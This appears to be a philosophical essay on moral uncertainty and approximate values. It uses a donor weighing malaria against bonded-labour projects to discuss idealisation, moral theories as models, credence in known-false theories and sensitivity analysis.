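# Acting under moral uncertainty when one's own values are only approximate

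## What approximate values are and what they approximate

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable, rather than about the facts. A person can know everything relevant about the consequences of a choice and still not know what to do, because they do not know how much each one matters. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask how such a person should choose while still uncertain. Catholic theologians argued over a version of this question in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The modern discussion is recent, and in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord counted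 only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the topic at length.

People often have a working set of values that they don't fully trust. A value function is a rule that scores options or outcomes by how good they are, whether or not anyone has written it down. A person's values are approximate when they have reason to think their value function simplifies or distorts what it should capture. How much they can do about that depends on what their values approximate, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

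### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

Factual uncertainty is the more familiar kind. In an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor called Jill has to treat a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him. Jill knows what she wants for her patient, but she can't tell which of the two drugs is the cure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns values to the outcomes. If a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an average value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, compared with 90 for A. So Jill should prescribe A, even though she is certain that one of the other two drugs would do more good.

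MacAskill and colleagues imagine Alice, who has £20 to spend. The money would buy either a pleasant restaurant meal or four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows this, but she doesn't know whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. More research on bed nets would not resolve that uncertainty.

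People without philosophical training also seem to distinguish moral from factual uncertainty. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates the distinction with a truck driver who cannot tell whether anyone is standing in the road, and a diner who knows how the animal on the menu lived and died but not whether animals have a moral status that would make it wrong to eat them. In Theisen's experiments, lay people's uncertainty about moral cases fell along two psychological dimensions that closely match the philosophers' distinction. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, uses the term "moral uncertaintism" for the view that the two kinds of uncertainty should be treated more or less alike.

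The usual description of someone like Alice is that she divides her credence among several moral theories. Credence is degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Each theory rates her options by choiceworthiness, which is how strongly the theory favours them. Alice might have credence 0.4 in a theory on which keeping the money is seriously wrong and 0.6 in a theory on which it is fine. MacAskill and colleagues ask which option a rational and morally conscientious person with those credences would prefer.

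### Using a score one knows to be incomplete

Some people are in a different position from Alice. Imagine a donor with £10,000 to give away who ranks projects by how many years of healthy life they add. A malaria project would add 50 years and a project that frees people from bonded labour would add 20, so the malaria project comes first. But the donor knows that this score leaves things out. It counts freedom only to the extent that it makes people healthier, and it doesn't count schooling or fairness in who benefits. If a friend asked whether health is all that matters, the donor would immediately say no.

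Alice can't tell which of several rival answers is right, whereas the donor has one answer and is nearly sure that it is wrong, at least as a complete account of what matters. The donor keeps using it because they can count years of healthy life and have nothing better available. (Some philosophers think that moral theories themselves are simplified models of this sort.) R. Eugene Bales distinguished a criterion of right, which settles what someone ought to do, from a decision procedure, which is a method for working it out. The donor uses the health score as a decision procedure but wouldn't defend it as a criterion of right.

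How different are the two states really? MacAskill and colleagues allow a "theory" in their framework to be partial, even a single consideration such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. That gives the donor a way to turn the known omission into ordinary moral uncertainty. Suppose the labour project would free ten people, and write the value of a project as

V = H + wF,

where H is years of healthy life, F is the number of people freed, and w is how many years of healthy life one person's freedom is worth. The health score sets w at zero. The malaria project has the value 50 and the labour project 20 + 10w, so the labour project is better if w is greater than 3. The donor can now spread credence over different values of w, just as Alice spreads hers over theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy redescribes a similar case in this way: someone torn between maximising welfare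 and maximising a mixture of welfare and beauty can think of themselves as certain that welfare counts and unsure whether beauty does.

This only works for omissions that the donor can name. A score may also omit something its user has never thought of, and then there is no w to attach a credence to. Or it may give the wrong weight to something it does count, for example by treating ten extra years for one person as equal to one extra year for each of ten people. Someone who says "my values are a simplification" usually means some of this too, and a list of theories with credences tends to understate how wrong the score might be.

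Conflict between a person's values can be mistaken for uncertainty about them. *Value uncertainty*, an essay that sorts the ways people can be unsure of their own values, gives the example of Dana, who wants both to maximise welfare and to respect people's rights absolutely. She knows she values both, but they conflict. If she gives each a weight, it reflects how important the value feels to her, not how likely it is to be correct. The donor may be partly in Dana's position, quite sure that freedom and health both count and unsure only how much of one to trade for the other.

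### Three things the score could approximate

If the health score is an approximation, there must be something it approximates. One candidate is a moral truth. According to moral realism, there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view w has a correct value, much as the distance to the moon does, and the donor can be wrong about it even if nobody ever finds out. The donor can improve the approximation by the usual means, such as argument, testing the score against cases, and finding out what other careful people think. Any value the donor picks for w is then provisional, and a later discovery could show that it was a bad choice.

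Another candidate is the donor's idealised values, meaning what the donor would value if they were fully informed and had reflected well. People's values do seem to respond to information. *Value uncertainty* gives the examples of Betty, who doesn't care about the wellbeing of octopuses but would if she learned more about their neurology and behaviour, and Cameron, who cares about his future self but would have to rethink this if he came to believe that personal identity doesn't persist over time. If idealised values are the target, w has a correct value as long as the donor's reflection would settle on one. The donor can improve their estimate of w by learning more or by trying to predict where reflection would lead. Someone who approves of how moral concern has widened in the past, from tribe to nation and beyond, might reasonably expect their idealised self to widen it further.

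The target could also be the donor's present values. The donor already cares about freedom, fairness and the rest in some rough proportion, which shows in what they choose and what upsets them, but they have never managed to put it into words. The health score is then an inaccurate record of those values. *Value uncertainty* treats finding out such values as a curve-fitting problem, because several sets of values can explain the same behaviour. A student who leaves revision to the last minute might value stress, or might just be bad at planning. Garry Kasparov lost to the chess computer Deep Blue, but nobody concludes that he wanted to lose. Even people examining their own behaviour have to separate what they value from what they believed and what they were able to do.

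The donor can improve their estimate of w by imagining a series of choices (would I give up 50 years of healthy life to free ten people? to free five?) and seeing where their answer flips. But the answers may shift with the wording of the question or the donor's mood, and *Value uncertainty* expresses doubt that people have a neat and lasting set of values at all. If the donor's answers scatter between 2 and 5 and nothing about them favours one number over another, there may be no more precise value to find. In that case, further introspection won't narrow the range, and the donor has to choose a number or do without one.

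These targets can differ. Suppose the donor now cares more about people in their own country than about foreigners. They might lose this preference on reflection, and even if they kept it, the moral truth might be impartial. If so, a score that ignores nationality would be a good approximation of what is actually valuable, but a bad one of what the donor values now.

### Whether a subjectivist has anything to be wrong about

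Much of the philosophical literature tacitly assumes realism. Lay people do not clearly share that assumption, and Theisen found that they differ from philosophers in what they take normative uncertainty to be about. *Why I Don’t Account for Moral Uncertainty*, a short forum essay, argues that if one person thinks bribery is wrong and another thinks it acceptable, neither is incorrect, just as neither is incorrect if one likes apples and the other finds them gross. A subjectivist, who rejects realism and thinks that values depend on people's attitudes, would then seem to have nothing to be uncertain about.

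The essay considers two ways to rescue moral uncertainty and rejects both. The opening move is a wager. Suppose that nothing matters if realism is false, and let P be the probability that realism is true. The value of an act is then

P × (its value if realism is true) + (1 − P) × 0,

so only the realist possibilities affect the choice, and one may as well act as if realism were true. The essay's answer is that every possible moral truth has an equally likely opposite. Utilitarianism, on which happiness is good, cancels against an "anti-utilitarianism" on which happiness is bad. This is hard to accept. Having no proof either way is not the same as having equal credence in both, and as one commenter on the essay pointed out, the mere fact that more people believe the one than the other should tip the balance slightly. The wager has its own problem, though, since many subjectivists will deny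 that nothing matters without realism.

The other rescue, which the essay credits to Ruairí Donnelly, is to give some weight to what one's future self will value. The essay's author sees this as a matter of personal preference and chooses not to. That seems fair, up to a point. Many changes in people's values are unwelcome, and someone who expects to become more selfish with age has no obvious reason to act more selfishly now.

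The commenter who doubted that utilitarianism and its opposite cancel out also asked about a version of yourself who is more rational and has thought about morality for longer. Appealing to such a self is the standard reply to the objection. A subjectivist can say that what is valuable for a person depends on that person's idealised attitudes, so their present attitudes can be mistaken. For example, a man might devote himself to the happiness of his puppy, not knowing that it is a simple robot with no inner life. A traveller might prefer New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and keep paying to swap one ticket for the next. Both would change their attitudes if they saw their situation clearly, and explaining their mistakes doesn't require moral facts independent of them. The donor may be in the same position if they have never met anyone who lived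 in bonded labour.

MacAskill and colleagues raise a difficulty for views of this kind, such as James Lenman's, on which wondering whether an act is wrong means wondering whether an improved version of oneself would disapprove of it. That is a factual question about a hypothetical person's psychology, and it leaves out a further doubt about whether the improved person's approval is any sign of rightness. Michael Ridge tried to repair the account by making moral certainty depend partly on how strongly a person wants to follow the ideal adviser, compared with their other desires. This has the odd result that anyone who falls in love becomes less certain of every moral judgement, because their strong new desires make the wish to follow the adviser relatively weaker.

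This criticism is aimed at non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements resemble desires rather than beliefs. A subjectivist can dismiss part of it by accepting that the question is psychological. The donor can still be wrong about something, which is all the reply to the apples argument needed. The further doubt, about why the donor should trust this improved person, is harder to dismiss.

### How much authority idealised values have

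The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, himself a subjectivist, has pressed that question. *Subjectivism and moral authority* illustrates his starting picture with Clippy, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips and would still do so after any amount of reflection. Humans care about love, joy, beauty and so on, and would also continue to, however long they reflected. On the subjectivist view, no further "value reality" makes one of them right and the other wrong.

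Idealisation is easy for Clippy. If its goal is written in its program, one can add knowledge and intelligence and check that the goal stays the same. People have no such stored goal, only a tangle of desires, habits, principles and second thoughts that idealisation must turn into definite values. Because there is nothing to hold fixed during this process and no independent truth to check the result against, the result depends entirely on the procedure.

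The obvious procedure for idealizing someone's values is to give them full information, which would produce a being nothing like the original person. Its favourite world might be full of things that the person cannot understand, let alone want. Information can also change people in ways that are hard to classify. Suppose a certain novel contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this can predict that reading it would make them an egoist who is glad to have read it. The facts about the book are not enough to tell whether this change is insight or brainwashing, so it is unclear whether the ideal version of the altruist reads the book. The order in which someone reads and experiences things may also matter, so one person could reach several different end points.

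It is hard to use a person's own attitudes to choose the procedure for idealising their values. People are as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about everything else, and if their present preferences about reflection settle the matter, those preferences can never be mistaken. The remaining option is to use the procedure they would choose after idealisation. This is circular, and even a bad procedure could pass the test, since a thorough enough brainwashing would leave its victim endorsing the brainwashing.

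Carlsmith concludes that idealised values have no built-in authority. People can make instrumental mistakes about things they already value, and they can choose how much to defer to the outcome of a given idealisation process. In a passage that Lukas Gloor quotes in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022), Carlsmith writes that the world can't tell anyone what to value, and "neither can your various hypothetical selves — unless you choose to let them".

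Even if the argument is right, reflection can still settle many questions. Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge, or agree on enough to be useful. For example, hardly any plausible future version of anyone will want to spend their life eating bricks. In the donor's case, suppose that every believable way of reflecting would put w somewhere between 4 and 6. The choice of project is then settled even though the exact number isn't, because the labour project wins whenever w is above 3. Setting w at zero would clearly be a mistake. If reflection would instead put w anywhere between 2 and 6, depending on how it went, the donor could learn a lot by reflecting, but reflection wouldn't settle which project to choose, and the donor would still have to decide.

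*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) sets out a dilemma about deciding what to value. The new values must be either continuous or discontinuous with the ones the person already has. If they are continuous, the person doesn't seem to be creating anything new. If they are discontinuous, it is hard to see what could have led the person to them, and the change looks like something that merely happened. The donor's decision is a mild case, because choosing w = 4 from a range that reflection has left open fits with caring about both freedom and health. The dilemma is more serious for someone who drops one of them altogether.

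Careful thought still has a point even if we are free to decide. In *Seeing more whole* (2023), Carlsmith revisits two reasons for someone who rejects objective moral truths to keep doing ethics. They may simply prefer their values to be systematic, and inconsistent preferences can leave them worse off, as the traveller's did. Carlsmith thinks both reasons have some merit but aren't enough to explain why ethics matters.

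### Gloor's replacement for "moral uncertainty"

Lukas Gloor thinks these difficulties are a reason to retire the phrase "moral uncertainty" wherever precision matters. His argument starts in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* (Gloor 2022), which asks how someone with only a vague view of moral reality can be confident that it exists. A realist might answer that one can see a big grey animal behind the bushes without knowing whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino, and that early chemists and mathematicians had similarly vague views of something that turned out to be real. Gloor replies that chemistry and mathematics have agreed methods for settling what counts as knowledge, while moral philosophy has none, so there may be nothing more definite behind the vague view. He concludes that anyone who is morally uncertain should either be uncertain whether realism is true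 or reject it.

The argument depends on how much a realist has to claim. Gloor grants that some moral statements, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong, are close to self-evident. But he doesn't count accepting them as realism worthy of the name, because they leave contested questions open, such as how to compare populations of different sizes. A realist who claims only that the self-evident statements are true can hold that view with any degree of confidence. Confidence that torture is wrong does seem to give the donor little reason to think there is a true exchange rate between freedom and health.

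Gloor proposes replacing the idea of moral uncertainty with three more specific ones, and more than one can apply to a person at once.

Deferring to moral reflection means discounting one's present hunches in favour of the values one would reach if "perfectly wise and informed". This is sensible whether or not moral realism is true, since an ideal thinker would have the best chance of finding the moral truth if there is one. It treats one's current values as an approximation that can improve. But somebody has to design the reflection. Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent AI adviser and virtual-reality experiments, and lists choices it would involve, such as whether to have company, whether to enhance one's own mind, and what to read first. Loneliness could affect the result, and so could the absence of any urgent problem to solve. A piece of candy might be so delicious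 that people who tasted it would give up all their other values for more. Making these choices well already requires some convictions, and Gloor sees no reason why a person fit to form convictions about how to reflect shouldn't also form a few about what is valuable.

A person's values are under-defined when nothing about the person, even after reflection, determines a unique set of values as theirs, and this can be true to different degrees. Gloor doesn't consider it a defect if the person has seen the possibility and accepts it. It becomes a problem when someone assumes there is an answer, waits for it to appear, and never gets into the habit of forming views. To the extent that a person's values are under-defined, no research will improve the approximation, and they must either commit to a view or stay undecided.

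Some people respond to metaethical uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether moral realism is true, by acting as if realism were true, in case it is. Gloor compares moral views to mountains seen through fog. Someone who sees several mountains and feels drawn to none of them loses nothing by looking further, in case there turns out to be only one. But open-ended reflection might take away the conviction of someone who has already found their mountain. Gloor denies that this conviction is worth less if others don't share it. Similarly, a marathon runner can keep training while knowing that other athletes train for the 100 metres and that "athletic fitness" has no single meaning.

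One commenter on Gloor's essay questioned how it could be safe to form moral convictions now, when people are still deeply confused about questions such as the nature of consciousness and may later have technology that makes them much better at thinking. Gloor answered that a conviction is little more than strong confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that one can hold it while staying open to arguments. This makes early convictions less alarming, but it also makes them less like decisions and more like predictions about oneself, which is in slight tension with the idea that people must create their values.

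In practice, having a value they haven't discovered yet feels to the donor much like not having that value at all. Gloor accepts that some of this uncertainty always remains. The donor can reflect for a while and see whether the range for w narrows. If it does, it makes sense to continue. If months of thought leave the range unchanged, that is weak evidence that the donor is free to choose within it.

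### Three reasons to give weight to other people's values

People other than the donor also have views about freedom and health. There are several reasons to let other people's values influence a choice, and these reasons differ in whose values count and how much.

The donor gives someone's values *evidential weight* by treating them as a sign of what is valuable, or of what the donor would value on reflection. Suppose people who have lived both with malaria and in bonded labour say they would give up many years of health to stay free. The donor concludes that w is probably higher than the donor had thought and moves money to the labour project. How much evidence other people's values provide depends on what the donor's values approximate. If there is a moral truth for them to approximate, any careful person's opinion may be evidence about it. If they approximate the donor's own idealised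 values, then, as Gloor argues, other people's disagreement need not weaken a conviction the donor has formed with a clear view of the options.

*Instrumental weight* is the weight one gives to others' values because doing so serves one's own. Suppose one donor cares mainly about malaria control and another mainly about schools. The second offers to put £10,000 into malaria control if the first puts £2,000 into a school. The first agrees, though they value schools no more than before. Even *Why I Don’t Account for Moral Uncertainty*, which dismisses doubt about one's own values, recognises good reasons to cooperate with people whose values differ.

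*Intrinsic weight* is the weight one gives to others' values for their own sake, whether or not those values are evidence of what is valuable and whether or not one gets anything in return. The people in a village that the donor supports want some of the money spent on repairing a shrine. The donor doesn't share their religion, doesn't take their wish as evidence that shrines are valuable, and will never need anything from them. The donor pays for part of the repair anyway, because the villagers care about it.

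## Moral theories as simplified models

The donor's health score is a simplification, and the theories that Alice divides her credence among may be too. Utilitarianism in its simplest form ranks outcomes only by the total welfare in them. In *Modelling in Normative Ethics*, Roussos (2022) argues that moral philosophers do much of their work by modelling, as scientists do when they study a simple stand-in for something too complicated to study whole. If so, it is unclear what it means to have credence in a moral theory.

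### How models simplify

Roussos begins with a fish pond. The number of fish this month depends on how many there were last month, but crowding slows their growth as the pond fills up. An equation for this is

N next month = 4 × N × (1 − N),

where N is the number of fish divided by the number the pond can hold. A pond that is a quarter full will be three-quarters full a month later, since 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75, and it will then stay at that level. The equation represents the pond, and an ecologist can study it in place of the pond. It is also idealised, since it ignores fishing and the differences between one fish and another. (An idealised model is only simpler than the real thing. It isn't an improved version of it, as idealised values are meant to be.)

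Some idealisations leave things out, as when an astronomer treats planets as points with mass and ignores their shape and colour. Others distort, as when a physicist treats a slope as frictionless when it has some friction. The distinction is not sharp. The health score leaves out freedom, and it may also distort the value of health by ignoring how the extra years are spread among people.

Models also produce artefacts, results that come from the modeller's choices and not from the thing modelled. The pond equation predicts that a completely full pond will contain no fish a month later, since 4 × 1 × 0 = 0. Overcrowding might kill many real fish, but hardly all of them. Scientists look for artefacts using sensitivity analysis. They change an assumption a little, for example by adding some air resistance to a model of a cannonball's flight, and check whether the result still holds. Roussos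 thinks ethicists should do this far more often.

Derek Parfit's version of a case from Thomas Nagel has the same features. A parent has a healthy child and a child with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit gives each child's wellbeing a number:

| | First child | Second child |
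|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 |

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Choosing the city leaves the first child 5 units worse off and the second child 1 unit better off, so a prioritarian will choose it only if a unit for the second child counts more than five times as much. Parfit warned that such figures suggest a precision that doesn't exist even in principle. The exact threshold of five is therefore an artefact, but the first child does have much more at stake, which Parfit built the table to represent.

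A model's purpose and idealisations together determine its domain of application, and nobody should expect it to work outside that domain. In an example Roussos borrows from the philosopher Paul Teller, physicists treat water as a continuous medium when they study waves, but as a mass of moving particles when they study how a drop of ink spreads. The two models contradict each other, yet each works well for its purpose, and someone who has both understands water better than someone who has only one.

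Roussos suggests that prioritarianism may have a limited domain too. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve criticise it using a case with only one child, who may or may not become disabled. With Parfit's figures and even odds, the suburb gives her an expected wellbeing of 17 and the city 15. A parent thinking only of the child's interests could reasonably pick the suburb. But a prioritarian who gives enough extra weight to the worse outcome must pick the city, just as if there were two children with competing claims. A prioritarian can reply that the view was only ever a model of conflicts between people. Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug defend it in a similar way, except that they take such conflicts to be the domain of morality itself.

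Bykvist and Roussos (2025), in *A plea for modelling in ethics*, go further and recommend that ethicists model more. Models are more local and less ambitious than theories, and two philosophers who hold different principles can use the same model to find where they disagree. Hardman and Hutchinson (2023) object that anyone who studies models, which are partial by design, must explain why they set aside the real situations available to them. The demand is fair when a real situation is simple enough to judge directly. But the donor can't compare a malaria project with a labour project without selecting some features to compare, which already simplifies them.

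### Why a known falsehood gets no credence

Roussos offers two interpretations of the familiar moral theories. On the first, utilitarianism and its rivals are real theories, comparable to Newton's laws, and people need models to apply them to particular cases. On the second, nobody has a moral theory yet, and utilitarianism is itself a model. Alice's credences still make sense on the first interpretation, because one of her theories might be exactly true. On the second, her theories are all false if taken literally, and she knows it. Roussos doesn't insist on the second interpretation and accepts that some ethicists are offering universal theories.

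Statisticians often face Alice's problem. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (Vassend 2018) gives the example of an equation that relates the minimum pressure in a tropical storm to its maximum wind speed. The equation rests on physically impossible assumptions, so it will be false whatever numbers a scientist puts into it. Scientists still assign nonzero probabilities to versions of the equation with different numbers. Vassend shows that this violates the axioms of probability. If a scientist's background knowledge entails that a hypothesis is false, the hypothesis's negation must have probability 1. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the hypothesis must have probability 0.

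Suppose Alice reasons the same way about moral theories and so gives each one zero credence. Under one standard rule, My Favourite Theory, she should follow the theory in which she has most credence, but all her theories tie. Under another, maximising expected choiceworthiness, she should average each option's choiceworthiness over the theories, weighted by credence, and choose the option with the highest average. But every option scores zero because all the weights are zero.

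The problem is much the same if Alice is nearly certain, rather than certain, that her theories are false. She might have credence 0.002 in one and 0.001 in another. She could scale these up to two-thirds and one-third, but she would need a reason to ignore the other 99.7% of her credence. This problem is an inference from Vassend's and Roussos's work. Neither makes the argument, since Vassend writes about statistics and Roussos doesn't discuss credence in moral theories.

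### Credence that a theory is closest to the truth

Vassend's own solution is to interpret a hypothesis's probability as the probability that it is the closest to the truth of those under consideration. Alice can then have credence 0.6 in utilitarianism while being sure it is false. Her credences also add up to 1 again because, barring ties, exactly one theory on her list is closest to the truth.

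Another solution, which Vassend credits to Jan Sprenger, interprets a hypothesis's probability as the probability it would have if one of the hypotheses under consideration were true. This lets Alice justify scaling up her tiny credences, but only by supposing something she rejects. Vassend argues that the two interpretations are equivalent. A reply, *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), accepts the basic idea but finds that the technical details need correcting.

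Some false claims are closer to the truth than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) notes that the claim that the solar system has nine planets is false, but much closer to the truth than the claim that it has nine billion. Closeness to the truth is different from probability. The donor can be almost certain that freedom has some value but learn little from that. If w is the number of healthy years that one person's freedom is worth, the claim that w is exactly 4.2 is almost certainly false, but it may be a very good approximation.

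Defining closeness in general is much harder. Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without losing any true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. One part of the proof shows that if a false theory A has a true consequence that another false theory B lacks, A also has a false consequence that B lacks. Because A is false, it has some false consequence. Joining this to the true consequence with "and" gives a false consequence of A that B can't share, because B would then have the true part as well.

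Philosophers have since tried other definitions, such as measuring how similar a world where the theory is true would be to the actual one. For moral theories, somebody would have to decide which similarities count, and that decision affects what the donor does. Suppose the true value of w is 4. The health score, which sets w at 0, is off by 4, and a rival score that sets w at 9 is off by 5, so the health score is closer. But the malaria project is worth 50 and the labour project is worth 20 + 10 × 4 = 60, so the donor would choose the wrong project using the health score and the right one using the rival.

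The donor could instead measure closeness by how badly a theory would mislead them in the choice at hand. This fits Vassend's conclusion that practical considerations partly determine which probabilities are rational. The donor's credences would then change from one decision to the next, even if they learned nothing new about ethics.

These credences also do not by themselves justify averaging over theories. A true theory gives correct figures for what is at stake, but the figures from a theory that is merely the closest on a list may be far off, and Alice has no guarantee that averaging several sets of wrong figures will lead to a good choice. Lastly, the approach requires the donor's values to be well defined, since otherwise no score is closer to them than all the others.

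### Leaving room for theories nobody has thought of

Alice could also add an entry for "some other theory" to her list. Philosophers of probability call this entry a catch-all. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, imagines someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. When they learn about short stories, their awareness grows, meaning they can now consider a possibility they couldn't before.

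People can sometimes see such changes coming. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that an agent can predict that she will become aware of something new, though never what it will be. In their stylised version of a decision in Australia in the 1920s, a conservationist has to choose whether to release a moth that might eat an invasive cactus, but she doesn't consider whether the moth might become a pest itself. (The real moth did destroy the cactus, though some other introduced species caused trouble.) Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given, so applying their idea to moral theories extends it. The extension seems natural, since moral philosophers also keep coming up with views that nobody had considered.

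Many philosophers think there is no principled way to decide how much credence the catch-all should get, because nobody has any information about possibilities they haven't thought of. De Canson argues that this is no reason to reject catch-alls, and that becoming aware of a new possibility amounts to drawing a finer distinction within what one already believed possible. On this view, the short stories were already part of "something else". Even if that is right, it permits Alice to have a credence in unknown theories without determining what that credence should be.

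A catch-all is useful to someone who thinks the true theory may be missing from the list, but much less useful to someone who is certain the theory is missing. All their credence then goes to the catch-all, which again leaves zero credence for the theories they can name.

Alice also can't work out what an unknown theory implies. Suppose she gives the catch-all 0.8 and has no reason to think that unknown theories favour either the meal or the bed nets. The catch-all then adds the same amount to both options, so her choice between them depends only on the theories that share the remaining 0.2. The catch-all can make a difference if many different theories would favour the same option, such as keeping some of the money until she knows more.

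### Uncertainty about value without theories

In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), Jennifer Rose Carr proposed that people divide their credence among hypotheses about how valuable their options are, rather than among moral theories, and choose the option with the highest expected value. She wanted to avoid intertheoretic comparisons, claims about how much is at stake on one moral theory compared with another.

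Her proposal also seems to help with theories known to be false, though this is a further inference. A complete account of what matters may be certain to contain errors. The claim that the labour project is better than the malaria project is much more modest, so the donor can have credence 0.7 in it while believing that every existing moral theory is false.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, doubts that dropping theories is enough to avoid the comparisons. His character Extani can't decide whether to eat fish because he can't decide between the views of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. Aboodi imagines that Extani finds two functions for scoring his options, one written by each philosopher. Extani no longer has to think about the theories as such, but he has no reason to believe the two functions use the same unit, so he can't average them.

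In Aboodi's other case, Inti is also unsure about eating fish, but her uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, she rates eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. If the two kinds of suffering matter equally, eating it falls to −6. Avoiding it stays at −1 because going without food she craves is equally bad either way, which lets her use the same unit throughout. With credence 0.5 in each hypothesis, eating scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.5 and avoiding scores −1, so she should avoid it. The comparison works because she built both hypotheses herself from the same unit, and Aboodi adds that it would be just as justified if she thought of them as theories.

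The donor is in a position like Inti's. They measure everything in years of healthy life, and a year for a malaria patient is worth the same whatever the donor decides about freedom. But w only has a meaning within the equation V = H + wF, which is also a model, and the donor has every reason to think it is false. If it is, the donor's credences in different values of w have the same problem as Alice's credences in her theories.

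To avoid this, the donor would have to be uncertain directly about each project's value, without using an equation. They could do this for two projects, but they would have to start again with every new pair, and they wanted a score in the first place because they found whole projects hard to judge. Carr's proposal also assumes that there is a correct function, determined by whichever moral theory is right. A donor who doubts that such a function exists can follow her procedure but can't use her explanation of what the numbers are estimates of.

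### Using each model only within its domain

Physicists use one model of water for waves and the other for ink, without dividing their credence between them. The donor could likewise use the health score to choose between two malaria projects, where nobody's freedom is at stake, and put it aside when comparing malaria with bonded labour. The donor needs some confidence that the score works for choices like the first, but doesn't need any credence that it is true.

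One objection is that a theory that gives monstrous answers in some cases shouldn't be trusted in others. Roussos considers a model that sometimes permits torturing children. One reply is that one should use a second model instead if it does equally well on the questions both can answer and also gets the torture cases right. Until someone finds such a model, ethicists have to work with flawed ones. Roussos adds that "it is just a model" can't be "a Get Out of Jail Free card". A philosopher has to derive the limits of a model's domain from its purpose and idealisations, and can't set them just to exclude the counterexamples.

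It can still be hard to tell where the limits are. For example, if prioritarianism applies only to choices between people, it is unclear whether it applies to bed nets. Each net lowers one child's risk of malaria, which resembles the case of the single child. But the donor also has to decide which children get nets, which is a choice between people. Most real health decisions seem to be mixed in this way.

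Physicists can discover that they are using a model outside its domain when its predictions fail. Ethicists mostly have to test their models against considered moral judgements, which may be least reliable in unfamiliar cases, so they may not notice when a theory no longer applies. This risk grows when someone searches hard for the option that scores highest under a theory, because the search may lead outside the theory's domain.

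Domains also don't settle what to do when two models cover the same choice and disagree. The donor must then either weigh the two models against each other, which brings back the question of what the weights mean, or look for conclusions that hold under both.

### A sensitivity analysis of the donor's score

Looking for such conclusions doesn't require any credence in the score. Zanetti (2023), in *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty*, distinguishes parametric uncertainty, where someone trusts an equation but not the numbers in it, from model uncertainty, where they doubt the equation itself. So far the donor has mostly worried about the number w, but the form of the equation may matter just as much.

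Suppose the donor sets w at 4. As before, the malaria project adds 50 years of healthy life, and the labour project adds 20 and frees ten people. The donor can then change one assumption at a time.

One change is to give extra weight to the worst off. If the bonded labourers are worse off than the malaria patients, the donor might count each healthy year for a labourer as one and a half. Another is to include schooling. If the malaria project also gives children 30 more years of school in total, and the donor values a year of school at 0.4 healthy years, schooling adds the equivalent of 12 healthy years to the malaria project.

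The donor should also check for double counting. They set w = 4 by imagining how much better a freed person's life would be, and they may have imagined that person in better health. But the score already includes the 20 healthy years the labour project adds, or 2 for each person freed. If the 4 includes those 2 years, freedom apart from health is worth only 2.

| Assumption | Malaria project | Labour project | Labour project is better if w is above |
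|---|---|---|---|
| Original equation | 50 | 60 | 3 |
| Extra weight for the worst off | 50 | 70 | 2 |
| Schooling included | 62 | 60 | 4.2 |
| Health taken out of w | 50 | 40 | 5 |

These figures are invented, but they show how much a choice can depend on the form of an equation. With the original equation, knowing that w was between 4 and 6 was enough to settle the choice. Two of the three changes reverse that choice at w = 4. The labour project wins under all four assumptions only if w is above 5, and the malaria project only if w is below 2. If the donor's estimate is between 2 and 5, they should probably stop refining it and check whether they have counted health twice. They can do that by imagining someone who is freed but whose health stays the same.

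The donor may be unable to settle the matter. Zanetti doubts that probabilities are the right way to represent model uncertainty, and notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has moved towards verbal levels of confidence. People who are especially averse to relying on a wrong model can choose an option that does well enough on a reasonable range of models and whose value varies little between them. The malaria project seems to fit this description, since it scores between 50 and 62 in the table, while the labour project scores between 40 and 70.

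But how stable a project looks can depend on the unit. If w varies from 2 to 6 in the original equation, the malaria project is always worth 50 years of healthy life, while the labour project is worth anything from 40 to 80. Dividing by w converts these values into people freed, and the malaria project then ranges from 25 down to about 8, while the labour project ranges from 20 down to about 13. A donor who wanted stability would choose the malaria project with the first unit and the labour project with the second, although nothing about the projects had changed. In both units, the labour project overtakes the malaria project at w = 3, so the donor can rely on that comparison more than on how steady either score looks.

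## Whether doubt about one's values should change what one does

The donor's sensitivity analysis assumes that doubt about w should affect where the money goes. Some philosophers deny this. They agree that a doctor who can't tell a cure from a poison should choose the safer option, but they think that doubts about morality usually don't change what people should do. If they are right, the donor is wasting time assigning credences to different values of w, because the right project depends on the true value of w.

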